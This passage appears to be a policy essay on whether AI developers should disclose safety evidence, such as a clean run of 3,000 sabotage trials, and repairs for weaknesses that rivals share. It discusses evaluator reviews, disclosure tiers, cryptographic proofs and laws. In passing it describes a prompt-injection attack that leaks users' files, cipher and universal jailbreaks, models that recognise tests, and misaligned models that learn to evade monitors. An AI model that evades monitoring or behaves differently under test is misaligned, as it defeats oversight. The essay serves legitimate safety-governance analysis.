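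Ciphers are a misleading model for AI safeguards in other ways. A good cipher needs only a short key to stay secret, and cryptographers can estimate how long it would take to guess. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for a language model's refusals. What the model has learned is spread across billions of numbers, attackers can keep trying new wordings until one works, and retraining a model takes much longer than changing a key. Many safeguards would fail more often if attackers knew their design, yet they still prevent some harm. Removing every safeguard that fails Kerckhoffs's test would leave people less safe, so it is more sensible to ask developers not to overstate how strong such safeguards are.

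The individual scenarios in a safety test, such as the run of 3,000 trials, are something like a cipher's key, because the developer can keep them secret and replace them if they leak. The general procedure, the scoring rules and the passing threshold are more like the cipher's design, and a good test should still work after the developer publishes them.

Some tests don't meet this standard. Models could recognise the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage scenarios from the kind of task, so keeping the exact wording secret does little good. The developer would need to change the test's design, and a company that withholds the design makes it harder for outsiders to notice the problem.

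### Security roles and safety evidence

In security research, whoever finds a flaw is usually outside the company that makes the product, and the disclosure deadline puts pressure on that company. These roles change when an AI developer holds evidence that a system is safe.

| Role | Software flaw | Clean result about the developer's own model | Method that repairs a weakness rivals share |
|---|---|---|---|
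| Finder | Usually an outside researcher | The developer | The developer |
| Maker | The company whose product has the flaw | The same developer | The developer and its rivals |
| Users | At risk until they install a patch | At no added risk from the model itself | At risk until their supplier adopts a repair |
| Attackers | Can use the details | Gain almost nothing | May learn about the weakness from the repair |
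| Fix | A patch | None needed | The method, or another repair that works |

Coordinated disclosure allows a delay so that the maker can write a fix. Evidence that a system is safe requires no fix, so the analogy gives a developer no reason to delay beyond the time it needs to check the result. But the analogy also gives little support for a duty to publish. The closest parallel in security is an audit that finds no flaws, and a company that keeps such an audit private isn't leaving its customers exposed to a known danger.

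A deadline is also harder to impose on a clean result, because the company that found the result also built the system. An outside researcher who finds a flaw can threaten to publish it, but can't do the same with a result that only the developer has, so the developer has to commit to a deadline in advance.

Google's new policy on its own products shows how that could work. Google will automatically publish outside researchers' reports of flaws if they are submitted on or after December 1, 2026 and earn $10,000 or more. It will publish each report at least 30 days after fixing the flaw, with exceptions for special events and grants that may involve unreleased products. An AI developer could similarly promise to publish every result of a certain kind of test within 30 days of finishing it. Because it would make the promise before knowing the results, it could not publish only the favourable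 ones. Google still has some control over which reports qualify, since it decides how much to pay for each one. An AI developer would need to define the tests its promise covers precisely enough to leave itself little choice about which results to publish.

The analogy fits much better when a developer withholds a method that repairs a weakness in rivals' models. Suppose a software company discovers a flaw in a component that its competitors also use. If it fixes its own copy and tells nobody, it leaves the competitors' customers exposed to a danger it knows how to remove. An AI developer that repairs a shared weakness only in its own model does much the same thing.

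Security norms require a finder to report a flaw, but usually not to write the patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* goes further, committing the company to include a candidate patch when its tools have produced one and it has access to the source code. Coordinated disclosure therefore strongly supports telling rivals about a weakness, but less strongly supports giving them the method for fixing it. The difference matters most when rivals can't find a fix themselves, because a warning alone then does little to protect their customers.

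The comparison with a withheld patch fits best when a developer knows about a specific weakness that its rivals have missed. Every developer already knows that jailbreaks exist, so a company with a somewhat better defence against them has a better product but no secret flaw to report. The argument for sharing that defence has to rest on the expected reduction in harm.

Telling a rival also does not protect its customers immediately. Willis (2025) points out that when one company supplies a patch to another, users remain at risk until they install the finished update. The rival's customers would likewise have to switch to the repaired model.

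### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Most proposals to adapt these rules to AI concern flaws that outsiders find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that reporting practices for AI lag far behind those in software security and proposes three changes. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, which would help developers reproduce the flaws and sort the reports. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Shared infrastructure would send each report to everyone the flaw might affect, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

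The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request, also recommends legal protection for outside researchers. It proposes a system for reporting adverse events, through which governments could learn about harm from AI products already in use.

Both proposals would help spread news of problems, but neither is mainly about a developer that keeps a repair to itself. The shared infrastructure in Longpre's proposal could help spread repairs too. If a coordinator already had a contact at every major developer, a company with a repair could reach them all with one message, and would find it harder to claim that it didn't know whom to tell.

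Some companies have accepted a similar principle for software. When Anthropic finds a pattern of flaws that affects many projects, its policy is to give every maintainer the information and support they need before the finding becomes public. The policy doesn't cover training methods, but a developer could apply the same idea to rivals' models.

### A repair that rivals need

Suppose the developer in the example discovers that instructions hidden in a web page can make its model send a user's private files to a stranger. The trick works in 200 of 1,000 trials. After the developer changes the model's training, it works in 10 of 1,000. The developer then tries it on its five rivals' models, which anyone can buy, and four of them fail about as often as its own model did before the change.

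The developer should start repairing its own model at once, but should tell the other developers about the weakness before it finishes. Security researchers can now turn a software patch into a working attack within an hour, and attackers might discover the weakness by comparing the developer's old and new models. If the developer released its repaired model before telling its rivals, it could put their customers in greater danger.

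A week is probably enough to confirm the finding and write it up. The developer should then contact the security teams of all five rivals on the same day, so that none benefits from a closer relationship with the developer. The fifth company needs the report too, because a variation of the trick might work on its model. The report should describe the weakness, include the tests that reveal it and explain the fix. It should leave out prices and release plans, which antitrust law makes risky for competitors to discuss.

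| Day | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Recognises that the weakness affects other companies and starts repairing its own model |
| 7 | Sends the weakness, the trials and the repair to all five rivals and a coordinator |
| 14 | Announces that it has reported a weakness and when it will publish the details |
| 22 | Asks the coordinator to pursue any rival that hasn't replied |
| 97 | Publishes the weakness and the repair, but not the most effective attack texts |

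The announcement on day 14 follows a practice that Project Zero began testing in 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team tells the public that it has done so and gives the deadline (Project Zero, 2019, since updated). Customers of the five rivals could then ask their suppliers what they were doing about the weakness, while attackers would learn only that one existed.

Day 97 gives the rivals 90 days, more than CERT/CC allows, because retraining and testing a model may take longer than patching a program. In the meantime, a rival could protect its customers by stopping its model from sending files without the user's approval, which might take only days. If attackers were already using the trick, the developer should expect a temporary measure like this within a week, the period Anthropic sets for software flaws under active attack.

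A much longer delay would be hard to defend. If attackers have a 10% chance each month of discovering the trick themselves, they have a 27% chance of finding it within 90 days and a 47% chance within six months. A six-month embargo, like the one Google DeepMind reportedly imposed on some papers, would therefore expose the rivals' customers to a large risk if the developer told the rivals nothing in the meantime.

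A rival might also offer its model as a free download. People who run old copies may never replace them, so they would still be at risk after day 97, and publication would tell more attackers about the weakness. The developer can reduce the danger by withholding its most effective attack texts, though a skilled attacker may not need them. It could also agree to a short extension if the rival is about to release a fix. But no deadline protects people who never update, and keeping the weakness secret indefinitely would leave them unaware that they need to update.

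The decision is harder if the repair also makes the model much more capable, or reveals a training approach that was very expensive to develop. The developer could then report the weakness and the trials on day 7 and offer to license the method. This would meet the usual standard in security research, since the rivals could look for their own repair.

If they find one before day 97, the developer can publish the weakness and keep its method private. If they don't, publishing the weakness would expose their customers to an attack the developer knows how to stop, and staying silent would leave those customers at risk without their knowledge. To justify either choice, the developer would need a reason for withholding the method that outweighs the danger to those customers. Lost sales would rarely be enough, but a serious risk that the method would help someone build a more dangerous system might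 be.

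## Disclosure to regulators, auditors and evaluators

A developer with good reasons not to publish its evidence can still show it in confidence to a regulator, an auditor or an outside evaluator. This avoids most of the misuse and much of the commercial loss that publication can cause. Whether it satisfies a duty to disclose depends on whose decisions the evidence affects. A customer deciding whether to trust a result of 3,000 trials without a failure may only need a competent outsider to confirm that the trials were sound. But a rival deciding how to train its next model needs the training method, which an auditor who has promised secrecy can't share.

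### Claims that weaken as access narrows

Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford propose three tiers of disclosure for conference papers that make safety claims about the most advanced models. Every claim belongs in the public tier unless the paper's authors can explain why it doesn't.

| Tier | When it applies | Who sees the test materials | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication would not materially raise misuse, security, privacy or legal risks | Everyone | A conclusion with the full weight of ordinary evidence |
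| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is feasible | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | Nobody outside the company | Background information, but not a decision to release a model |

Their main rule is that authors must weaken a claim to fit what others can check. A developer that shows nobody its test materials could still write that it saw no sabotage in its own trials, but not that the model falls below a danger threshold or that the trials justify releasing it.

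When fewer people have seen the evidence for a claim, the readers who must act on it have less reason to believe it, even though the claim is no less true. The rule also gives a company that wants to make a strong claim a reason to let somebody check it. But the rule can only weaken claims that companies make, so it does not affect a developer that says nothing about its clean run or never submits a paper.

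Companies might also choose whichever tier suits them, so reviewers would check the choice, and the panel could insist on publication if it found the materials harmless. Another worry is that strict rules would drive companies away from the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that if a company can't satisfy even a confidential panel, readers learn something about its claim.

The panel would have five to seven members serving three-year terms, with rules against recent ties to the company under review. A single expert could review non-hazardous materials. The panel would take at most five papers in its first year, which is very few given that twelve leading companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

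Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the controlled tier with an invented model, tested on 2,400 prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The panel accepts the claim that the model stays below a threshold, but lists three gaps in its public statement. The verdicts of the program that judged the answers differed from those of most human judges on about 8% of a sample of 200. The testers didn't give the model the software it would need to act over many steps. Nobody checked whether the model recognised the test.

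If the 8% held for the whole set, about 190 of the 2,400 verdicts would differ from those of human judges. Readers can estimate this from the panel's statement without seeing any prompts, but they couldn't from the score alone.

### The 3,000 trials in each tier

The same developer could make three different claims about its clean run, depending on how much it let others see.

| Tier | What the developer discloses | Strongest claim it could make |
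|---|---|---|
| Public | The scenarios, code, scoring rules and exact model version | The trials are consistent with a sabotage rate of at most about 0.1% in scenarios like these, and anyone can check |
| Controlled | The same materials to a panel, and a summary to the public with reasons for the secrecy | The same bound, with the panel's caveats |
| Restricted | The result and the reasons for the secrecy | The developer saw no sabotage in 3,000 of its own trials |

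The controlled tier probably suits this run best, because later models could learn to recognise published scenarios. Since the scenarios involve deception, the proposed rules would require the full panel.

Suppose the panel rereads 300 of the 3,000 transcripts, chosen at random. If the developer's graders missed sabotage in 30 transcripts, the panel has a 96% chance of drawing at least one of them. If they missed it in only three, the chance is 27%, even though three missed cases would raise the upper bound on the sabotage rate from 0.1% to about 0.26%. So the panel would probably discover careless grading but could easily overlook a few errors that matter.

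Reading 300 transcripts at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that reviewing one paper takes 40 to 60 hours across all the members, so the transcripts would take up about all of that time. The panel might do better to read 100 transcripts and spend the rest of its time on how the developer chose its scenarios, whether it had run other tests, and how often the model recognised these as tests.

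I think a review like this satisfies the duty to disclose a result to customers, as long as the panel can publish bad conclusions as well as good ones. Customers want to know whether somebody competent has looked for mistakes, and they rarely want to read the scenarios themselves.

### Confidential review in practice

Anthropic argued in a 2025 report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the report, which consisted mostly of evidence of safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows what an outsider could do with private access to such evidence.

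Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, an internal critique and samples of test data. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on, including that Anthropic had not trained the model to make its chain of thought look innocent. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Someone who had only the public report could not have asked for those details. If it had gone uncorrected, the error would have made the model's visible reasoning look like stronger evidence than it was.

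METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic had overstated how confidently it could rule out evaluation awareness. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues. Anthropic dealt with some of them, and the final version listed three, some of which were new.

The review also had limits. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into the models, and it could interview only one employee about the checklist. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic examine the review before publication, although METR reports that the company changed nothing.

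Later reviews were less favourable. In 2026 Anthropic also published an argument about the catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. An evaluator's approval is more credible when the evaluator has also publicly withheld it, as METR did here.

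Governments also test models under private arrangements. Charnock and colleagues note that British and American testers found Anthropic's and OpenAI's unpublished filters vulnerable to attacks that included disguising requests in ciphers and "universal" jailbreaks that worked on many requests. A government tester can publish favourable evidence even if the developer has not, but only for the models it can test. The UK's AI Security Institute did so with its sabotage tests of Anthropic's models.

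### Evaluators with employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company said an evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. It compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks.

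Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Its staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

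These terms were hard to agree on. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The dispute is likely to recur because the same information can be both a trade secret and necessary for judging a model's risk.

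| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Its findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions | Had worked there from August 12 to October 29 and published an assessment |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material on the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Findings that Anthropic approves | Earlier pilot review published, with a further review announced in October |
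| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redactions | Agreement signed for four months' work |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Terms not given in OpenAI's summary | Agreement signed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Tests of a model's alignment, with selected results | No results about models used only inside OpenAI | Agreement signed for six weeks' work |
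| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Agreement signed |

OpenAI signed its four agreements on November 16. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but argues they fall short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the evaluators have no access to the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. None of the evaluators is checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar objections. They know the company well but are in a dispute with it.

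Apollo's work bears most directly on the question of withheld safety evidence. It will assess whether OpenAI's training avoided rewarding models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests failed to provoke subversion, whether models attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. If the findings are reassuring, Apollo will have published evidence of safety that outsiders could not have gathered.

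OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Without that right, readers could not tell a gap in Apollo's knowledge from one OpenAI had imposed.

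### When the evaluator publishes and the evidence stays private

METR's November 5 assessment of Anthropic shows how much readers learn under the more generous arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

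In the 2025 review, by contrast, METR called Anthropic's redactions relatively small and justified on balance. The two assessments show that better access for an evaluator need not mean more evidence for the public. They do not prove that Anthropic had become more secretive, because they concern different subjects. Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR for much of it, although they at least know how much is missing.

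An evaluator who has seen both versions of a document can also tell readers when the public one gives a different impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one case. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

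The public statement may well have been true, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but a reader could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3. Only someone with access to the private version could have corrected that impression.

An evaluator's independence is harder to judge than its access. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it used free computing credits. Accenture is the consultancy that Anthropic first named as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A favourable report from a business partner may be accurate, but customers have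 less reason to rely on it.

### Reports on models used inside the company

Some of the most important evidence concerns models that a company uses internally to write code, generate training data or do safety research. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report four kinds of information about these models every 90 days, or sooner if the models' use changes significantly.

| Information | Benefit of disclosure | Risk of disclosure |
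|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, such as how far internal models are ahead of released ones | Outsiders can follow the pace of progress and spot sudden jumps | Rivals learn about strategy and may speed up in response |
| Usage, such as how long models work without human steering | Outsiders can estimate how serious an accident could be | Rivals learn about working methods, and the company may attract criticism |
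| Safety measures, such as monitoring and the results of attempts to defeat it | Outsiders gain assurance and may find weaknesses | Attackers or misaligned models could learn to evade the safeguards |
| Governance, such as forbidden uses and who has access | Outsiders can judge whether the company manages the risk responsibly | Weak rules become public, and the company may avoid examining itself closely |

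For most of these risks, Charnock and colleagues recommend a general public summary and a detailed private report. For example, a company could publish that its models help write training code and tell only a regulator which parts they write. Charnock and colleagues accept that private reporting can still hurt a company, since a regulator may also dislike what it reads. When companies publish their rules, one with strong rules may see that its competitors' are weaker and decide that its own need no improvement.

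The clean run of 3,000 trials would fit in the third row of the table, because Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how internal models score on tests for misalignment. But they would put four other disclosures first: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how internal models differ from public ones, what safety measures are in place, and how much of the training process human experts review. A company could therefore make all four disclosures without reporting its best evidence that the model is safe.

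The proposal is more useful on methods, where Charnock and colleagues distinguish training that shapes how a model behaves from safeguards that catch attackers or misbehaving models. They think describing the training will generally not reveal specific vulnerabilities, but describing a particular monitor might. If they are right, a company has less security reason to hide its training method than its monitoring, and one that hides its training method is more likely to be protecting a commercial advantage. But a one-line description of the training would not let a rival reproduce it.

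Outsiders cannot easily verify such reports. In one attempt to verify them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risk. According to a summary of METR's report, the companies decided which non-public evidence the report could include but had no editorial control over the rest.

### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography may let a developer prove a result without showing the model to anyone. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a short string of characters computed from the model's parameters. The string doesn't reveal the parameters, but the developer can't later substitute a different model that matches it. An auditor can commit to a test set in the same way.

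The developer then runs the model on the tests and produces a *zero-knowledge proof*. This file lets anyone verify that the committed model achieved the stated score on the committed tests, without revealing the parameters, questions or answers.

Researchers have shown that the central step is possible for fairly small language models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proofs that a model with 13 billion parameters produced its output correctly. Each proof took less than 15 minutes to generate and occupied less than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, 3,000 proofs would take about a month on the same equipment. Generating proofs for the sabotage trials would take much longer, because the model is larger and works through many steps, using tools whose output the proofs would also have to cover.

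A zero-knowledge proof can hide the tests from the public but not from the developer, who has to run the model on them. A *trusted execution environment* can hide them from both. It is a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't normally read. The developer loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted tests. The chip then runs an agreed program on them and signs a statement of which program ran and what score it produced.

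In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of this kind and used it to run standard tests on Llama 3.1, Meta's openly available model. The approach is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from processors that were meant to be sealed.

Both techniques prove that a particular calculation produced a particular result. Suppose a developer proves that its grading program found no sabotage in 3,000 trials. The program may still have missed half of the sabotage, or the model may have recognised the test scenarios. Customers may also receive a different version of the model. To rule that out, the developer would have to prove which version produced each answer, which would be very expensive.

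The developer could also run twenty sets of trials and prove only the best result, though registering each set with an auditor beforehand would rule this out. For the other problems, someone would have to examine the scenarios and transcripts and judge the test itself. Technical verification mainly protects against a developer that lies about its score, which is a serious risk but probably not the most common reason to doubt a safety claim.

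Technical verification has one clear advantage over an auditor: it could make controlled disclosure easier and less frightening. A developer that fears leaks might let an outsider run secret tests on its model in sealed hardware, even if it would never hand over the model. But both sealed testing and a proof of the results keep the developer's training method secret, so outsiders learn that the model did well but not how to make another model do the same.

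### What the law requires

The main laws and codes on advanced AI combine public summaries with confidential filings.

| Rule | What developers publish | What they file with officials |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that includes the results of catastrophic-risk assessments | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents |
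| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Confidential quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and reports of safety incidents |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full framework and model reports, and reports of serious incidents |

California's SB 53 places its most demanding duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks must explain how they reduce catastrophic risk and manage the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies exactly what developers should reveal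 about internal models.

The EU Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Code requires signatories to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and to tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model to develop or test other models.

Illinois will instead require annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315, as Tam notes. These audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models, because a developer may release and replace several models between audits.

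California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The EU Code lets a company remove details from its public summaries if publishing them would weaken its safety measures or expose sensitive commercial information.

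These rules cover some favourable evidence. A large developer in California has to summarise the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments for a new model, whether the results are good or bad. It would have to include the 3,000 trials when it released the model if they formed part of such an assessment, but might not have to if its researchers ran them as a separate experiment. If the developer never released the model, the result might appear only in a confidential summary to California's Office of Emergency Services.

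SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives outsiders some protection against selective disclosure. A developer that published only its clean run and hid several failures in similar trials could be at legal risk, unless it had acted reasonably and in good faith. Withholding only the clean run would be unlikely to make anyone underestimate the danger.

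The rules require companies to disclose little about their safety methods. California's frameworks must describe how a developer applies safety measures, and the EU's model reports must describe them to the AI Office in more detail. But none of these rules requires a company to give its rivals a working method. It can describe a training technique well enough to satisfy a regulator without explaining it well enough for a competitor to use, and then redact the most useful details as trade secrets.

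The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary and adds no legal duties. The six companies that signed it agreed to four layers of control: technical controls and monitoring, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method.

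Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outside auditor reports its findings to the board committee, and publication isn't mentioned. An audit that finds no problems could therefore satisfy every layer without customers learning of it. The companies' promise to hold meetings and set standards is more likely than the audits to spread safety methods, but each company can still decide what to share at the meetings.

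### Why an auditor cannot stand in for a rival

A competent auditor can approve secrecy that keeps a method from rivals, as METR did in its 2025 review. Anthropic had redacted technical details of how it filtered its training data and trained its models. METR weighed the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency. It accepted the redactions partly because the details would plausibly have helped competitors, and it judged that disclosing them would have had little or negative benefit for transparency or safety.

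METR may have been right about those details, and outsiders can't tell whether they included a valuable safety method. But when a technique makes models safer, helping competitors is the main benefit of sharing it. An auditor who counts that help only as a disadvantage to the developer overlooks the benefit to people who use the competitors' models.

Disclosing a method only to an auditor can lose much of the benefit of publishing it. In the earlier example of five rivals, publication reduced their combined yearly risk by 2 percentage points, because each had a 40% chance of adopting the method. If only an auditor sees the method, the reduction is zero. If the auditor also announces that the method exists and works, and this gives each rival a 10% chance of developing an equivalent, the reduction is 0.5 points, a quarter of what publication would achieve. These numbers are invented, but an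 announcement is unlikely to help rivals as much as the method itself.

Evaluators can still help methods spread without breaking confidentiality. METR publicly recommended that Anthropic explore filtering discussions of scheming out of its training data, and any developer can read that advice. METR has also tested the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to notice when one company has solved a problem that the other still has. It could recommend a general approach to the second company if it would have thought of that approach without the first company's secrets, though it may be hard to tell whether it would have.

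A developer could go further and let its evaluator state publicly that the developer is withholding a method that would substantially reduce a serious risk at other companies. METR already has a similar right to criticise Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they conceal. Customers and regulators could then press the developer to license the method, and rivals would know whom to ask for it. The evaluator's right would need to be narrow, because companies would show evaluators less if every useful technique led to public criticism, just as a duty to publish test results may lead them to run fewer tests.

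A regulator that receives a developer's method may not pass it on to other companies, even though it has contact with all of them. An official who receives the method in a confidential filing may have no power to share it, or may not recognise its importance. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received warnings about the operator error behind it but did not send them to the power companies. A developer that relies on a regulator to distribute its method should at least ask whether the regulator will do so.

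The most direct remedy is to extend controlled disclosure to the rivals' safety teams. An evaluator could pass on the technical details, so that the companies would not need to talk to each other and risk discussing prices, output and release plans, which worries antitrust lawyers. If the developer fears misuse by criminals, sharing the method with five rival teams bound by contract is not much more dangerous than sharing it with a team of outside evaluators. If it fears that the rivals themselves would use the method to build more powerful systems, an auditor's review can help settle whether that danger outweighs the benefit to the rivals' customers only if the developer asks the auditor that question.
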